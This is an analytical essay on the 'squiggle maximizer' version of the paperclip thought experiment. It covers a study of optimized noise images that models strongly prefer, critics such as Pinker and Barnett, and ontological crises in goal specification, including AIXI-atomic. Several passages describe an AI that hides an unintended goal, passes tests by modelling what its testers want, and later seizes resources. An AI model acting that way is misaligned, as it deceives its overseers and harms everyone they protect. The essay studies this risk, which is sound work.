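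*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed walkthrough of the study, describes how the researchers made the images. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels over 500 steps, each time to raise the model's preference score. For one version of Qwen, the score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and settled near 4.5. The finished images still look like noise to people, but the models describe kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, a woman holding a laughing baby, and a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden.

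When the researchers mixed 30 images with 644 written descriptions and had models rank them all, the optimized images ranked above at least 97 per cent of the descriptions, including the end of world hunger and a cure for cancer. The preference also affected what models did in another test, where a model chose repeatedly among four unlabelled options, one of which led to optimized images. Over 100 rounds, three models picked that option 61, 82 and 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random choice. The images evidently kept much of their appeal after repeated viewing.

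This result is the best experimental parallel to squiggles so far. Training left each model with preferences that nobody had specified exactly, and the input that best satisfied them was a small pattern, 256 pixels square, that looks worthless to us. An image optimized for one model has little or no effect on others, so the exact pattern seems to depend on that model's accidental details. This is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by a goal that looks randomly rolled.

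The parallel is weaker because the models describe seeing kittens and babies, so they may simply like kittens and babies and have mistaken noise for them. Someone who loves cats and mistakes a cushion for a cat in the dark doesn't want a universe of cushions. Similarly, an AI that cared about real kittens, and could check whether it was looking at one, would have no use for the noise. If the AI instead cared about its own preference score or about what came through its camera, the noise would be exactly what it wanted, and discovering that there were no kittens would change nothing. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities because it measures preferences between inputs, whereas Yudkowsky's machine has a utility function over the outside world.

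The researchers, not the models, searched for these images. They had access to each network's internal workings and could calculate how every pixel affected the score. A future AI might be able to search its own preferences in this way, but these models only chose among the options they were given.

It is also unclear whose preferences the study measured. Ren told *Fortune* that the team optimized only one thing, "what do you prefer, A or B". The Center for AI Safety found that the resulting images also raised the models' own happiness ratings and made their writing more cheerful, which suggests that the measures have a common source. But the philosopher Jeff Sebo says in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) that the models may be playing a character and reporting what a helpful assistant would feel. Williams likewise argues that such tests don't separate pleasure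 and pain from preferences, value judgements or role-play.

Whether the models are role-playing matters more here than whether they feel anything, since a squiggle maximizer needs no feelings. If a model picks the option that the character it is playing would like, its choices in a harmless test may be a poor guide to what it would do with a lot of power.

The study also does not test whether a model's goal adds up separate scores, which is the feature that makes squiggles small and numerous. The researchers fixed the size of the images, so the search could not favour smaller ones, and the models chose between single experiences. A test for this feature would need to measure whether a model prefers a thousand copies of its favourite image to one large copy, and how much it would give up to add one more copy to the thousand.

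## What the restatement concedes to critics of the paperclip example

Most critics of the paperclip example objected to the story, not to a claim about what training does to a network. They found it silly because it seemed to need reckless engineers and a genius AI that misunderstands plain English. Yudkowsky accepts some of these complaints, so his restated version avoids them.

### Nobody would give such an order

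The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Pinker accepted that a machine designed only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, but thought that this is why nobody would build one. He argued that engineers never design complex technology to do one thing regardless of the consequences, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. He also accused people who fear AI of a "two-step", imagining an outlandish machine without obvious safeguards and then warning that we need them.

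Yudkowsky concedes the point about the order, as he had earlier in his conversation with Sam Harris. The complaint about safeguards doesn't apply to his version either, because the company in it monitors its system and corrects the misbehaviour it finds.

The disagreement is then about whether safeguards work. In an essay of the same year, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker finds it absurd that people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would put it in charge without testing it. He expects engineers to develop AI in small steps and keep adjusting it for safety. As evidence, he notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

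That record is impressive, but it came from learning from accidents. When a boiler explodes, investigators find out why, and engineers build the next one differently. A boiler also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. In the squiggle story, the machine passes its tests because it has worked out what the testers want, and the first accident anyone notices comes too late to learn from. Pinker could reply that less capable systems will make smaller, visible mistakes first, which would give developers the feedback he is counting on. Whether they would learn enough from it depends on how well a system can hide a goal, which Pinker doesn't discuss.

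### A clever machine would know what was meant

Pinker's second reason for calling the paperclip scenario "self-refuting" is that its AI is brilliant enough to turn one element into another, yet wrecks everything through an elementary misunderstanding. He argues that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't build a superintelligence and forget to include that ability.

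This is a good objection to the version in which someone orders the machine to make paperclips. A machine able to take over the steel industry would very probably realize that the factory's owner wants to stay alive. Yudkowsky's version removes the misunderstanding, since his machine knows what its developers want.

He doesn't grant that a machine that understands a wish will therefore share it. MIRI's technical agenda of 2017 used contraception to illustrate the difference. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only because it leads to reproduction, and this hasn't turned them against contraceptives.

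Pinker nearly makes this argument himself. In the same essay, he says that people who expect intelligent machines to crave power confuse intelligence with motivation. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes, and he calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence". If he is right, intelligence alone won't make a machine care about people, any more than it will make it crave power. Pinker also says that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, but these can be the machine's own goals. A machine that balances making staples against making clocks with perfect judgement would meet his standard without giving people any weight.

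ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes a similar remark, in which Pinker calls a system "artificially stupid" if it pursues paperclips while "oblivious to every other goal". A machine might be oblivious to our wish to live because it doesn't know about it, or it might know and not care. Only the ignorance would be stupid by Pinker's own account of intelligence.

One of Pinker's scenarios is a version of the smiling-faces story, in which people train an AI on pictures of smiles and then ask it to maximize human happiness. He treats the result as another case of an AI misunderstanding a request, but the AI could know that its makers wanted happy people and still pursue something else, because the pictures shaped what it aims at.

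### Bent wire and unused clips

People call something a paperclip because of what it is for. An unused clip counts, but it is less clear whether a straightened clip does, or a bent wire that happens to hold two sheets together. One sceptic in an online discussion asked which arrangements of atoms are supposed to count, and whether a cockroach is a paperclip maximizer too, since it behaves as if it wanted to fill the universe with its DNA.

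As someone replied, the paperclips are a metaphor and nobody expects a literal paperclip maximizer. But a machine that maximizes anything still needs a way to score every arrangement it could make. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Yudkowsky asks how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. He chose diamond to get around the scoring problem, because it makes the goal "physically crisp". Diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four neighbours, whatever anyone uses it for, and squiggles can also be defined by their physical structure alone.

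Some cases remain unclear. The atoms on a diamond's surface don't have four carbon neighbours, and anyone who specifies a molecule has to decide whether a half-assembled one counts. A chemist could settle these questions by choosing a definition, at least as long as the machine's model of physics still includes atoms.

The vagueness may also lie only in the English word "paperclip". A network that has learned to score objects by how much they resemble paperclips might give 0.95 to an ordinary clip, 0.6 to a bent wire and 0.9 to a microscopic speck of metal with the right outline. It would have no undecided cases, because it would give every object a score. A machine that maximized the total score would make specks, because they score almost as high as clips and use far fewer atoms.

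The objection therefore gives some support to the restated example. If human use makes something a paperclip, and the learned score captures only part of that use, then the highest-scoring object may be something nobody would call a paperclip. A network that had fully learned how people use paperclips would give the speck a score near zero.

### A reflective mind would drop the goal

In 2004 Keith Henson suggested that the machine might rethink what paperclips are for, and this idea still has supporters. In July 2024 someone preparing a paper on the subject asked LessWrong's readers about the idea that advanced AIs might develop their own ethics. A reader answered that this would help us only if those ethics happened to favour humans.

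Yudkowsky concedes nothing here. The LessWrong entry kept the old answer under its new title, that the machine won't change its goal because it would then make fewer paperclips. But an editor added a footnote conceding that "empirical versions of moral realism could hold in practice". Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The empirical version is presumably that capable minds tend to arrive at good values in practice, even if they don't logically have to. The editor also remarked that human values are a small target among all possible minds, but not such a small one among minds that evolved.

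Some critics of the paperclip example expect a thinking machine to revise its aims. The old answer, that the machine would protect its goal, is weaker in the squiggle version because the machine doesn't start with a clear goal. Nate Soares wrote in 2023 that the first AI minds will be a "spaghetti-code mess" without a separate goal for the rest of the system to serve. He expects their eventual behaviour to depend on how they reflect and resolve their internal tensions. On this account, the critics are right that reflection changes the machine's goals, at least until it has resolved those tensions.

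Critics still need a reason to think that a machine revising its drives will end up with good ones. If none of its early drives concerns people, comparing them with one another won't add one that does. If some do, as Amodei's account of humanlike motives suggests, reflection could strengthen those and discard the rest, or it could do the opposite. Soares's description fits both outcomes.

### What the new version has to assume

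In both versions the machine ends up with a worthless goal, but they rest on different assumptions.

| Objection | What the version with an order assumes | What the version with an accidental goal assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would give the order | A reckless owner or a careless programmer | Tests that miss a hidden goal |
| The machine would know what was meant | A machine that misreads its makers, or follows their words regardless | A machine that understands its makers but doesn't share their aims |
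| "Paperclip" depends on human use | A sharp definition of a paperclip | A score for every arrangement of matter |
| A reflective mind would drop the goal | A fixed goal from the start | A muddled mind that settles on a goal with no place for people |

Most people already believe something like the view in the middle column. They have seen officials apply a rule to the letter with absurd results, and they know stories about genies who grant wishes too literally. Anyone who accepts that a machine might be this literal can work out the rest of the paperclip story.

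The right-hand column consists largely of claims about what training produces, which thought experiments about genies can't test. Experiments have shown that training can leave a system with an unintended goal, but not that a system which understands its developers well will usually have a goal that leaves people out. Yudkowsky made his story more realistic about engineers by dropping the bad instruction, but that was the part that needed no technical argument.

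### Barnett's charge

Some critics think this change came suspiciously late. Matthew Barnett makes the best-known version of this charge in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He contends that MIRI researchers used to expect two separate difficulties and now talk as if there had only ever been one.

Barnett agrees that they always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and always thought it would be hard to make it care about those values. But he says they also expected trouble with a task in between, which he calls value identification. The task is to obtain an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understands our values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie or say nothing.

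His evidence includes Yudkowsky's essay on the hidden complexity of wishes, where someone who wishes for his mother to be further from a burning building might get her thrown out of it. He also cites a 2017 talk by Soares on giving smarter-than-human AI the right objectives. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

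By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could give sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to ask such a model how good an outcome is and use its answers as the function. He thought this function would be about as reliable as an average person's judgement. This wouldn't make an AI care about the answers, but it would solve a problem that MIRI had described as hard.

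Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions, which he considered straightforward, from getting it into the AI's preferences. He wrote that good predictions help only in the way that smooth ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. The complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to get into the preferences.

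Much of this answers a claim Barnett had explicitly said he was not making. Soares, who admitted he only half understood Barnett's point, eventually replied more directly. Barnett had assumed that ordinary people can identify things that are safe to pursue with superhuman force. Soares denied that they can do so directly, or in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligence. If Soares is right, a function that matches average human judgement isn't good enough, because the machine will search for whatever scores highest and may find a case the function gets badly wrong. Barnett accepts such errors could occur, but thinks millions of AIs with roughly human abilities and values would help people deal with them.

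### How short the message has become

One participant tried to state the disagreement in terms of information. Yudkowsky thinks human values are too long a message to get into an AI's goals by luck. Barnett answers that the message is now very short, because a program can ask GPT what is good. Another participant objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem.

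A third commenter suggested a better measure, which is how complicated a goal is for a system that already has a detailed model of the world. Suppose it would take a million bits to describe human values from scratch, but only 30 to point to them inside a model that has learned about people from their writing. Barnett is right that 30 bits are far easier to specify correctly than a million. But the model also contains the idea of "whatever the people rating my answers will approve of", which might take 25 bits to point to. If both goals earn the same reward in training, and each extra bit halves a goal's chance of being learned, the wrong goal is 32 (2⁵) times as likely as the right one.

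These numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides can look at the same model and draw opposite conclusions. A system that knows a lot about people can easily specify human values, but also many goals that resemble them. That knowledge doesn't make a particular molecule easier to specify, so Barnett's observation counts more heavily against squiggles than against bad goals in general.

Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences without having them. The question is fair, because if the answer makes no difference to what the model does, it can't support a forecast of what the model will do. One of MIRI's defenders conceded that current language models do care about our preferences, and said the issue is whether they would still care when much more powerful. He said he would change his mind somewhat if developers could build models that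 resist jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules) without relying on separate filters, and people can at least check whether that happens.

### Correction, retreat or stronger claim

Yudkowsky is correcting his readers on the point about understanding. MIRI's 2017 agenda states that it isn't enough for a system to be able to figure out the intended goal, and the abstract of Soares's earlier paper on value learning has a similar line. MIRI therefore held this position before GPT-4.

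Readers had reason to picture a literal-minded machine. Chen, reporting on Bostrom's work in 2014, described the danger as an agent that "lacks common sense", and Soares was still using the example of Mickey's broom three years later. The squiggle maximizer, by contrast, has plenty of common sense. To the extent that the paperclip example warned that people would struggle to state what they want, its defenders have retreated, and Barnett is right that they should acknowledge it.

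They were also wrong about timing. Rob Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Barnett quotes a 2010 exchange in which Yudkowsky responded "Well said" to the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Anyone who believed this would expect machines to understand us only shortly before they became uncontrollable, too late for developers to use that understanding. A later reviewer of Barnett's post thought the whole community had changed its mind on this point. The reviewer wrote that in 2007 its members had believed that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form, and that it would kill everyone first.

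The restated example claims more than the original. Someone who accepts the original can still hope that better instructions will prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky now says that good instructions wouldn't be enough, because developers don't know how to make a system want what they ask for. This claim needs stronger evidence than the original did, and GPT-4's grasp of ethics doesn't provide any.

It also doesn't follow that the good news about instructions is irrelevant. Let *p* be the chance that developers specify the wrong goal, and *q* the chance that training instils a bad goal even if they specify the right one. The chance of ending up with a bad goal is then

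*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

if a wrong specification always leads to a bad goal. Suppose someone had put *p* at 50 per cent and lowers it to 10 per cent after using GPT-4. If they think *q* is 40 per cent, *P* falls from 70 to 46 per cent, which is a big improvement. If they think *q* is 95 per cent, *P* falls only from 97.5 to 95.5 per cent. Barnett's evidence should therefore reassure most people considerably and Yudkowsky hardly at all, but only if Yudkowsky has good independent grounds for so high a *q*.

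## How a goal about atoms can lose its meaning when physics changes

Yudkowsky used diamond as his example to avoid the vagueness of "paperclip". He counts carbon atoms bonded to exactly four others, where a carbon atom is any atom with six protons in its nucleus. A squiggle defined by its atoms and bonds seems equally precise. Both definitions depend on atoms and bonds, but a machine that does its own science may conclude that these are not basic features of the world.

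A precise definition can still be wrong. The revision history on LessWrong shows that an article on this problem first defined diamond as carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours each, and that someone later corrected the number to four. Carbon atoms in graphite have three neighbours, so a machine built to the earlier definition would have filled space with graphite.

### When atoms stop being basic

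Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is easy to state. The agent then replaces its model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. As a result, it can no longer tell how good a given state is. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that an agent must resolve it before making plans.

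People can have such crises too. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives losing faith in God as a clear example, much like Ngo's medieval believer who stops believing in souls. But learning that the world is very different from how it seemed doesn't always cause a crisis. For example, students who take quantum mechanics rarely stop caring about their friends.

De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about physics. He finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and an input is only a sign of that change. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes an agent that earns rewards when smiling faces appear in its video feed. He expects a capable agent to put a photograph in front of the camera and keep it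 there. Such an agent might be dangerous, but it would not be a squiggle maximizer, which has to care about squiggles it will never see.

### Three senses of "well defined"

De Blanc's worry is that the agent's original goal "may not be well-defined" in its new ontology. This could mean several things. The old goal is a function *U* that gives a number to every state of the old model, and the agent needs a function *V* that does the same for the new one. We can ask whether *V* is:

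- complete, meaning that it gives some value to every state of the new model;
- faithful, meaning that it agrees with *U* about familiar cases;
- unique, meaning that no other function is both complete and faithful.

A function that gives every state of the new model a score of zero is complete, but useless as a guide to making diamonds. A function can also be faithful without being complete, if it scores lumps of diamond as before but gives no score to an atom in a quantum mixture of bonded and unbonded states. Yudkowsky leaves such cases "to the reader". He thinks any exact definition will do, as long as whatever scores highest under it is still something we would call diamond.

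Relativity gives an example where *V* is not unique. Yudkowsky's scoring rule for paperclips counts the seconds each one lasts, which is clear enough in Newton's physics, where everyone measures the same time. In Einstein's physics, a diamond travelling at about 87 per cent of the speed of light ages one second for every two that pass on Earth. An agent could score it by Earth's clocks or by a clock that travels with it. Both rules cover every diamond and agree with Newton at everyday speeds, but Earth's clocks give the fast diamond twice the score. Yudkowsky chooses the travelling clock for diamonds. That choice is sensible, but the older rule doesn't require it, and a machine that stored its diamonds on fast spacecraft would get a very different score under each rule.

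Soares expects that an accurate quantum model would still contain something that corresponds to atoms, much as a model of atoms contains something that corresponds to water, but he warns that the correspondence may be "convoluted and full of edge cases". If he is right, a faithful *V* probably exists, but there may be many. De Blanc offers a method for translating goals between simple models. He ends by suggesting that programmers could score only some of a model's states and have the agent extend the scores to the rest. This would make the goal complete, but the agent might be able to extend the scores in more than one way.

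### Why AIXI cannot count diamonds

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky started, describes several ways to specify his diamond maximizer and explains why each would probably fail. It begins with AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter.

At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that take its actions as input and produce observations and rewards as output. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. AIXI discards any program whose output doesn't match what it has seen so far. It uses the remaining programs to predict the total reward from each possible course of action up to some time limit, and takes the first step of the best one. No real computer could do all this, but AIXI is still a standard ideal.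 *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence.

It would be hard to make AIXI maximize diamonds instead of rewards, because we know what the programs' outputs mean but not what happens inside them. If AIXI has a webcam, part of each program's output is a prediction of what the webcam will send. The program may also represent carbon atoms internally, but there is no general rule for finding them. The Arbital article describes a hypothetical program that predicts well by simulating a whole universe, waiting for a superintelligent civilization to evolve there, and getting that civilization to guess the next bit. To find out how much diamond there is, someone would have to decode the civilization's thoughts, and this would work only if the civilization had already worked out the answer.

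This is an extreme case of a general problem. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that models can make exactly the same predictions while having radically different internal structures. More flexible versions of AIXI have the same problem. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to many goals other than collecting rewards, but these goals are still about the history of the agent's actions and inputs. Such an agent could have the goal of filling its history with pictures of diamonds, and it could do that by pointing its webcam at a screen that shows them.

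### A machine that believes only in atoms

The Arbital article therefore restricts the hypotheses. In a version called AIXI-atomic, every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, and all the hypotheses use the same encoding. Each atom is recorded as a number, which is 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. To measure diamond, the machine counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, a tutorial version of the article, allows these universes up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles. The machine also uses a fixed rule to predict what its real webcam will show from the simulated light that falls on a simulated webcam.

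Suppose the programmers build the machine with the physics of about 1910. That physics already failed to explain some observations, so the article assumes they add whatever patches they need to match everything they have seen. At first the machine may do what they want, because simple atomic universes predict its observations well and the diamonds in those universes correspond to real ones.

Then it sees something its programmers never saw. For example, it might fire electrons at a crystal and find that they spread out like waves. The simple atomic universes would produce a different pattern, so the machine discards them. A human physicist would start to consider other kinds of universe, but AIXI-atomic cannot, because all its hypotheses are about classical atoms.

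It can still explain the results in at least two ways. The atoms in its equipment might just happen to move in ways that imitate quantum physics, but this hypothesis needs extra bits to specify every new coincidence. Or a gigantic computer built out of classical atoms might be simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. Describing the computer and its program takes a lot of bits, but accounting for further experiments takes hardly any more.

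Suppose the computer hypothesis takes 10,000 more bits to describe than its rival, but the rival needs one extra bit for each surprising reading it treats as a coincidence. After 10,000 such readings, the two hypotheses are equally likely. After 20 more, the computer hypothesis is about a million times as likely (2²⁰). These figures are invented, and the article argues only informally that the computer would be the simplest explanation left. But the general reasoning is plausible, because a number of bits that grows with each reading will eventually exceed a fixed one.

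The machine now believes that everything it can see is a simulation. To the machine, the carbon in its laboratory is data in the giant computer's memory, not an atom with the code 6, so a mountain of diamond in our world scores nothing. Diamonds count only in the outer universe, where the machine thinks the computer is.

The Arbital article says it isn't obvious what the machine would do next. Any effect its actions have on the outer universe comes through what the computer calculates. Storing one result might leave a few more carbon atoms bonded in the computer's memory than storing another, and the machine could choose between actions on that basis. It might also look for ways to influence whoever built the computer. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes such an agent as believing that its inputs are an illusion of subatomic particles.

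Strictly speaking, AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis, because it never replaces its ontology. It doesn't need a function *V*, since *U* still applies to every universe it can represent. De Blanc expected an agent to be unable to plan until it had resolved its crisis, but AIXI-atomic keeps making plans to improve a world that doesn't exist.

### Why better beliefs would not help

Letting the machine believe in quarks, the particles inside protons, would not be enough to prevent this. The tutorial describes a version that can consider universes with other laws of physics, but whose utility function gives them all a score of zero because it can't identify any carbon atoms in them. This machine would accept quantum physics as almost certainly true and still behave like AIXI-atomic.

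Let *D*(*h*, *a*) be the amount of diamond the machine expects in a classical universe *h* if it takes action *a*, and let *c* be the score it gives to any quark universe, whatever happens there. The expected utility of the action is

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*h*) × *D*(*h*, *a*) + *P*(quarks) × *c*

where the sum runs over the classical universes. The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is best. If the machine instead gives quark universes zero probability, the last term disappears and the probabilities of the classical universes all increase by the same factor. This doesn't change the ranking of the actions either.

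Suppose the machine assigns a one in a million chance to living in a simulation inside a classical universe. It can either make 10³⁰ diamonds in our world, with no effect on that outer universe, or add five diamonds to it.

| How the machine treats quark universes | Expected score for 10³⁰ diamonds here | Expected score for 5 diamonds in the outer universe |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them no probability | 0 | 5 |
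| Scores them all 0 | 0 | 0.000005 |
| Scores them all 7 | 6.999993 | 6.999998 |
| Counts the diamonds in them | about 10³⁰ | 0.000005 |

In the first three rows, the machine pursues the five diamonds in a universe that almost certainly doesn't exist. It makes diamonds in our universe only in the last row, and that requires someone to specify what counts as a diamond in a world of quarks.

A constant score makes the goal complete but not faithful, because it rates a diamond and a heap of soot equally. The equivalence also holds only if the classical universes keep some probability. If the machine ruled them out and gave every quark universe the same score, its goal would give it no reason to choose one action over another.

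### The same trouble without new physics

According to the Arbital article, a realistic agent would face this problem long before it discovered new physics. It couldn't track every atom, so it would think in terms of wings when designing an aircraft and in terms of atoms when doing chemistry. It would also keep looking for more efficient ways to represent the same things.

An agent might store a diamond cube, 3 millimetres on each side, as a list of about 5 × 10²¹ atoms and their neighbours, with each carbon atom recorded as a 6, its atomic number. If the agent then learns to store the cube as one line that gives its material, shape and size, its beliefs about the cube hardly change. But the cube now scores zero under a goal that counts 6s bonded to four other 6s, because the new description doesn't list any atoms.

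This case is easier than a change in physics. If the agent can turn the short description back into the full list, it can count as before, and its score will be complete and faithful. If the short description leaves out details, such as stray nitrogen atoms in the crystal, several different counts may fit. Even when a correct translation exists, someone has to find it. The tutorial describes a programmer who looks for the concept of carbon by showing the AI graphite and diamond through its webcam and checking which parts of its model respond. The AI then reorganizes its model, and the programmer has to start again.

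Pärnpuu thought in 2016 that this had not yet become a practical problem because programmers could step in. The obvious extension is for an AI to ask its programmers what its goal means whenever it is unsure. But the AI also has to know what a programmer is. If its model defines programmers as certain arrangements of carbon atoms, it may no longer be able to find any.

Asking its developers would help a squiggle maximizer even less. A diamond maximizer's programmers knew what they meant by diamond, so they could tell it whether a strange new material counts. Training produced the squiggle goal without anyone intending it, and the machine has no reason to care what its developers think about squiggles. It can only check a new version of its goal against its own past judgements. When several versions agree with all of those judgements, wanting to keep its goal doesn't help it choose between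 them.

### What depends on the fixed hypotheses

AIXI-atomic ends up believing in a giant computer because its programmers built it to consider only classical atoms. The example shows what can go wrong when someone writes a goal for one kind of universe and the machine has no way to apply it to any other. It isn't evidence that an AI able to revise its physics would start working for an imaginary outer universe.

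The Arbital article calls its own setup unrealistic and says this particular mistake might not happen now, because we know about quantum mechanics. The risk it raises is from discoveries we haven't made yet, since people have known about quantum fields for less than a century. An AI trained on today's books would learn about atoms and quantum physics together, so a goal formed during training might already connect to both. If so, only a later change in the AI's understanding of physics could cause the crisis.

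A sceptic commenting on the Arbital article called the problem "an artifact of the toy example". The sceptic argued that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the AI's model of the world, an approach the sceptic considered unworkable anyway. An AI that had learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same method to work out what the word refers to under a new physical theory. The sceptic added that Bostrom seemed to have reached the same objection independently, and that people at MIRI fell back on a subtler, unpublished justification when pressed. The sceptic still thought that getting an AI to care about things in the outside world was a real problem.

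This objection is especially strong for squiggle maximizers, because nobody writes their goals by hand. A neural network's internal representations change throughout training, so a goal that lasts until the end must have survived many small changes in how the network represents the world. This is weak evidence that the goal could survive a large change, because training never tests the network on undiscovered physics.

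## Ways of carrying a pattern goal into a new physics

De Blanc's paper on ontological crises also describes a method for translating a goal from an old model into a new one. Other writers have asked whether an agent should keep its goal when its model changes, and whether a goal has to be about basic physics.

### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc starts with two models that each have a limited number of states, and an agent whose goal *U* scores every state of the old one. He looks for a map, *φ*, that takes each new state to the old state it corresponds to. Where the match is unclear, the map gives probabilities. The agent then scores a new state by averaging the old scores:

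*V*(new) = Σ *φ*(old | new) × *U*(old)

where the sum runs over the old states.

To choose among the possible maps, de Blanc asks that each model be able to simulate the other. This takes a second map, *ψ*, from old states to new ones. To predict what an action will do in the new model, the agent translates its present state into the old model with *φ*, works out the result there, and translates that back with *ψ*. The answer should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent will see. Let *Tˣ* be a model's table of what action *x* does in each state, and *A* its table of what the agent sees there, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. De Blanc minimizes

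Σ *D*(*T₁ˣ* ‖ *ψT₀ˣφ*) + *D*(*A₁* ‖ *A₀φ*) + Σ *D*(*T₀ˣ* ‖ *φT₁ˣψ*) + *D*(*A₀* ‖ *A₁ψ*)

where the sums run over the actions. *D* measures how far one set of predictions is from another and is zero when they match. (The terms with *A* follow his description in words, because his printed formula has an extra factor there that doesn't fit the sizes of the tables.)

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best map from ten runs was this:

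| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is the agent's new goal. It gives the fifth square a score of 1 and the others 0, so the goal of standing at the right end carries over exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square instead, its new goal would be the second row, which gives 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the new middle square.

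In the old corridor, the second square was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, those descriptions fit different squares, and the old goal doesn't determine which description mattered. The ends don't raise this problem, because the agent can see when it has reached one.

The half score makes no difference to an agent that can just as easily stand on the second square and score 1. It would matter if the doubtful case took fewer resources. A squiggle maximizer makes whatever scores most for the resources it uses, so if a doubtful pattern scores 0.5 and needs only a third as many atoms as a clear one that scores 1, the machine will fill space with the doubtful pattern.

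De Blanc's *V* is complete, since the map covers every new state, and it is faithful about the right end. But the program found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The simulation is also rough. An agent that moves right from the new middle square will certainly reach the fourth square, but the route through the old model gives that only about a 36 per cent chance. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models. A model that tracks 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, and the map needs a column for each.

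Wentworth and Lorell ask when a concept is guaranteed to have a translation. They assume that two models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that each model's hidden quantities explain everything connecting those parts. They prove that a hidden quantity in one model can always be worked out from the hidden quantities of any other such model only if each part of the world alone is enough to reveal it. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring one chunk of the gas gives the temperature of the rest, so any adequate later theory has to contain temperature in some form.

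Their result seems to apply more readily to kinds of molecule than to counts. A drop from anywhere in a jar of benzene shows that the jar holds benzene, but not how many molecules are in the rest. Once a machine had translated the kind, it could still recover the count by going through the jar bit by bit. Wentworth and Lorell add that quantities of this sort don't always exist, and their guarantee applies only where the old theory's predictions were right.

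### Valuing what a thing turns out to be made of

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes the simpler rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, you should by default value Y as you valued X. In its example, people value warmth itself, not just the feeling of it, and then scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles in motion gives these people no warm feeling, so they might decide that there was never any real warmth to care about. The article recommends that they go on valuing warm water, because the motion of its particles is the heat they valued all along.

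The rule is normative. Arbital accepts that an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that has come to care about moving particles, and that neither would want to become the other. The argument is meant for someone who is still confused, and it relies on the intuition that ending up valuing nothing isn't very sensible. People may well find this convincing, but a machine that lost interest in molecules on learning about quarks would not be making a logical mistake, so the argument can't be used to predict what a squiggle maximizer would do.

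The rule works best when X turns out to be one thing. If the imaginary people had also counted the heat of chilli peppers as warmth, they would find they had been valuing two physically different things, and they would have to decide whether to keep both. X may also turn out not to exist. Suppose they had decided that warmth was good because of caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat was made of. They could value whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity, or they could give up on warmth. They could also return to the feeling they had before they heard of caloric and attach it to moving particles.

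Going back is possible only if the feeling came before the theory. A machine whose goal formed in training may have no earlier version of that goal to return to if the goal exists only as a score computed from its learned model of the world.

### Goals that need no lowest level

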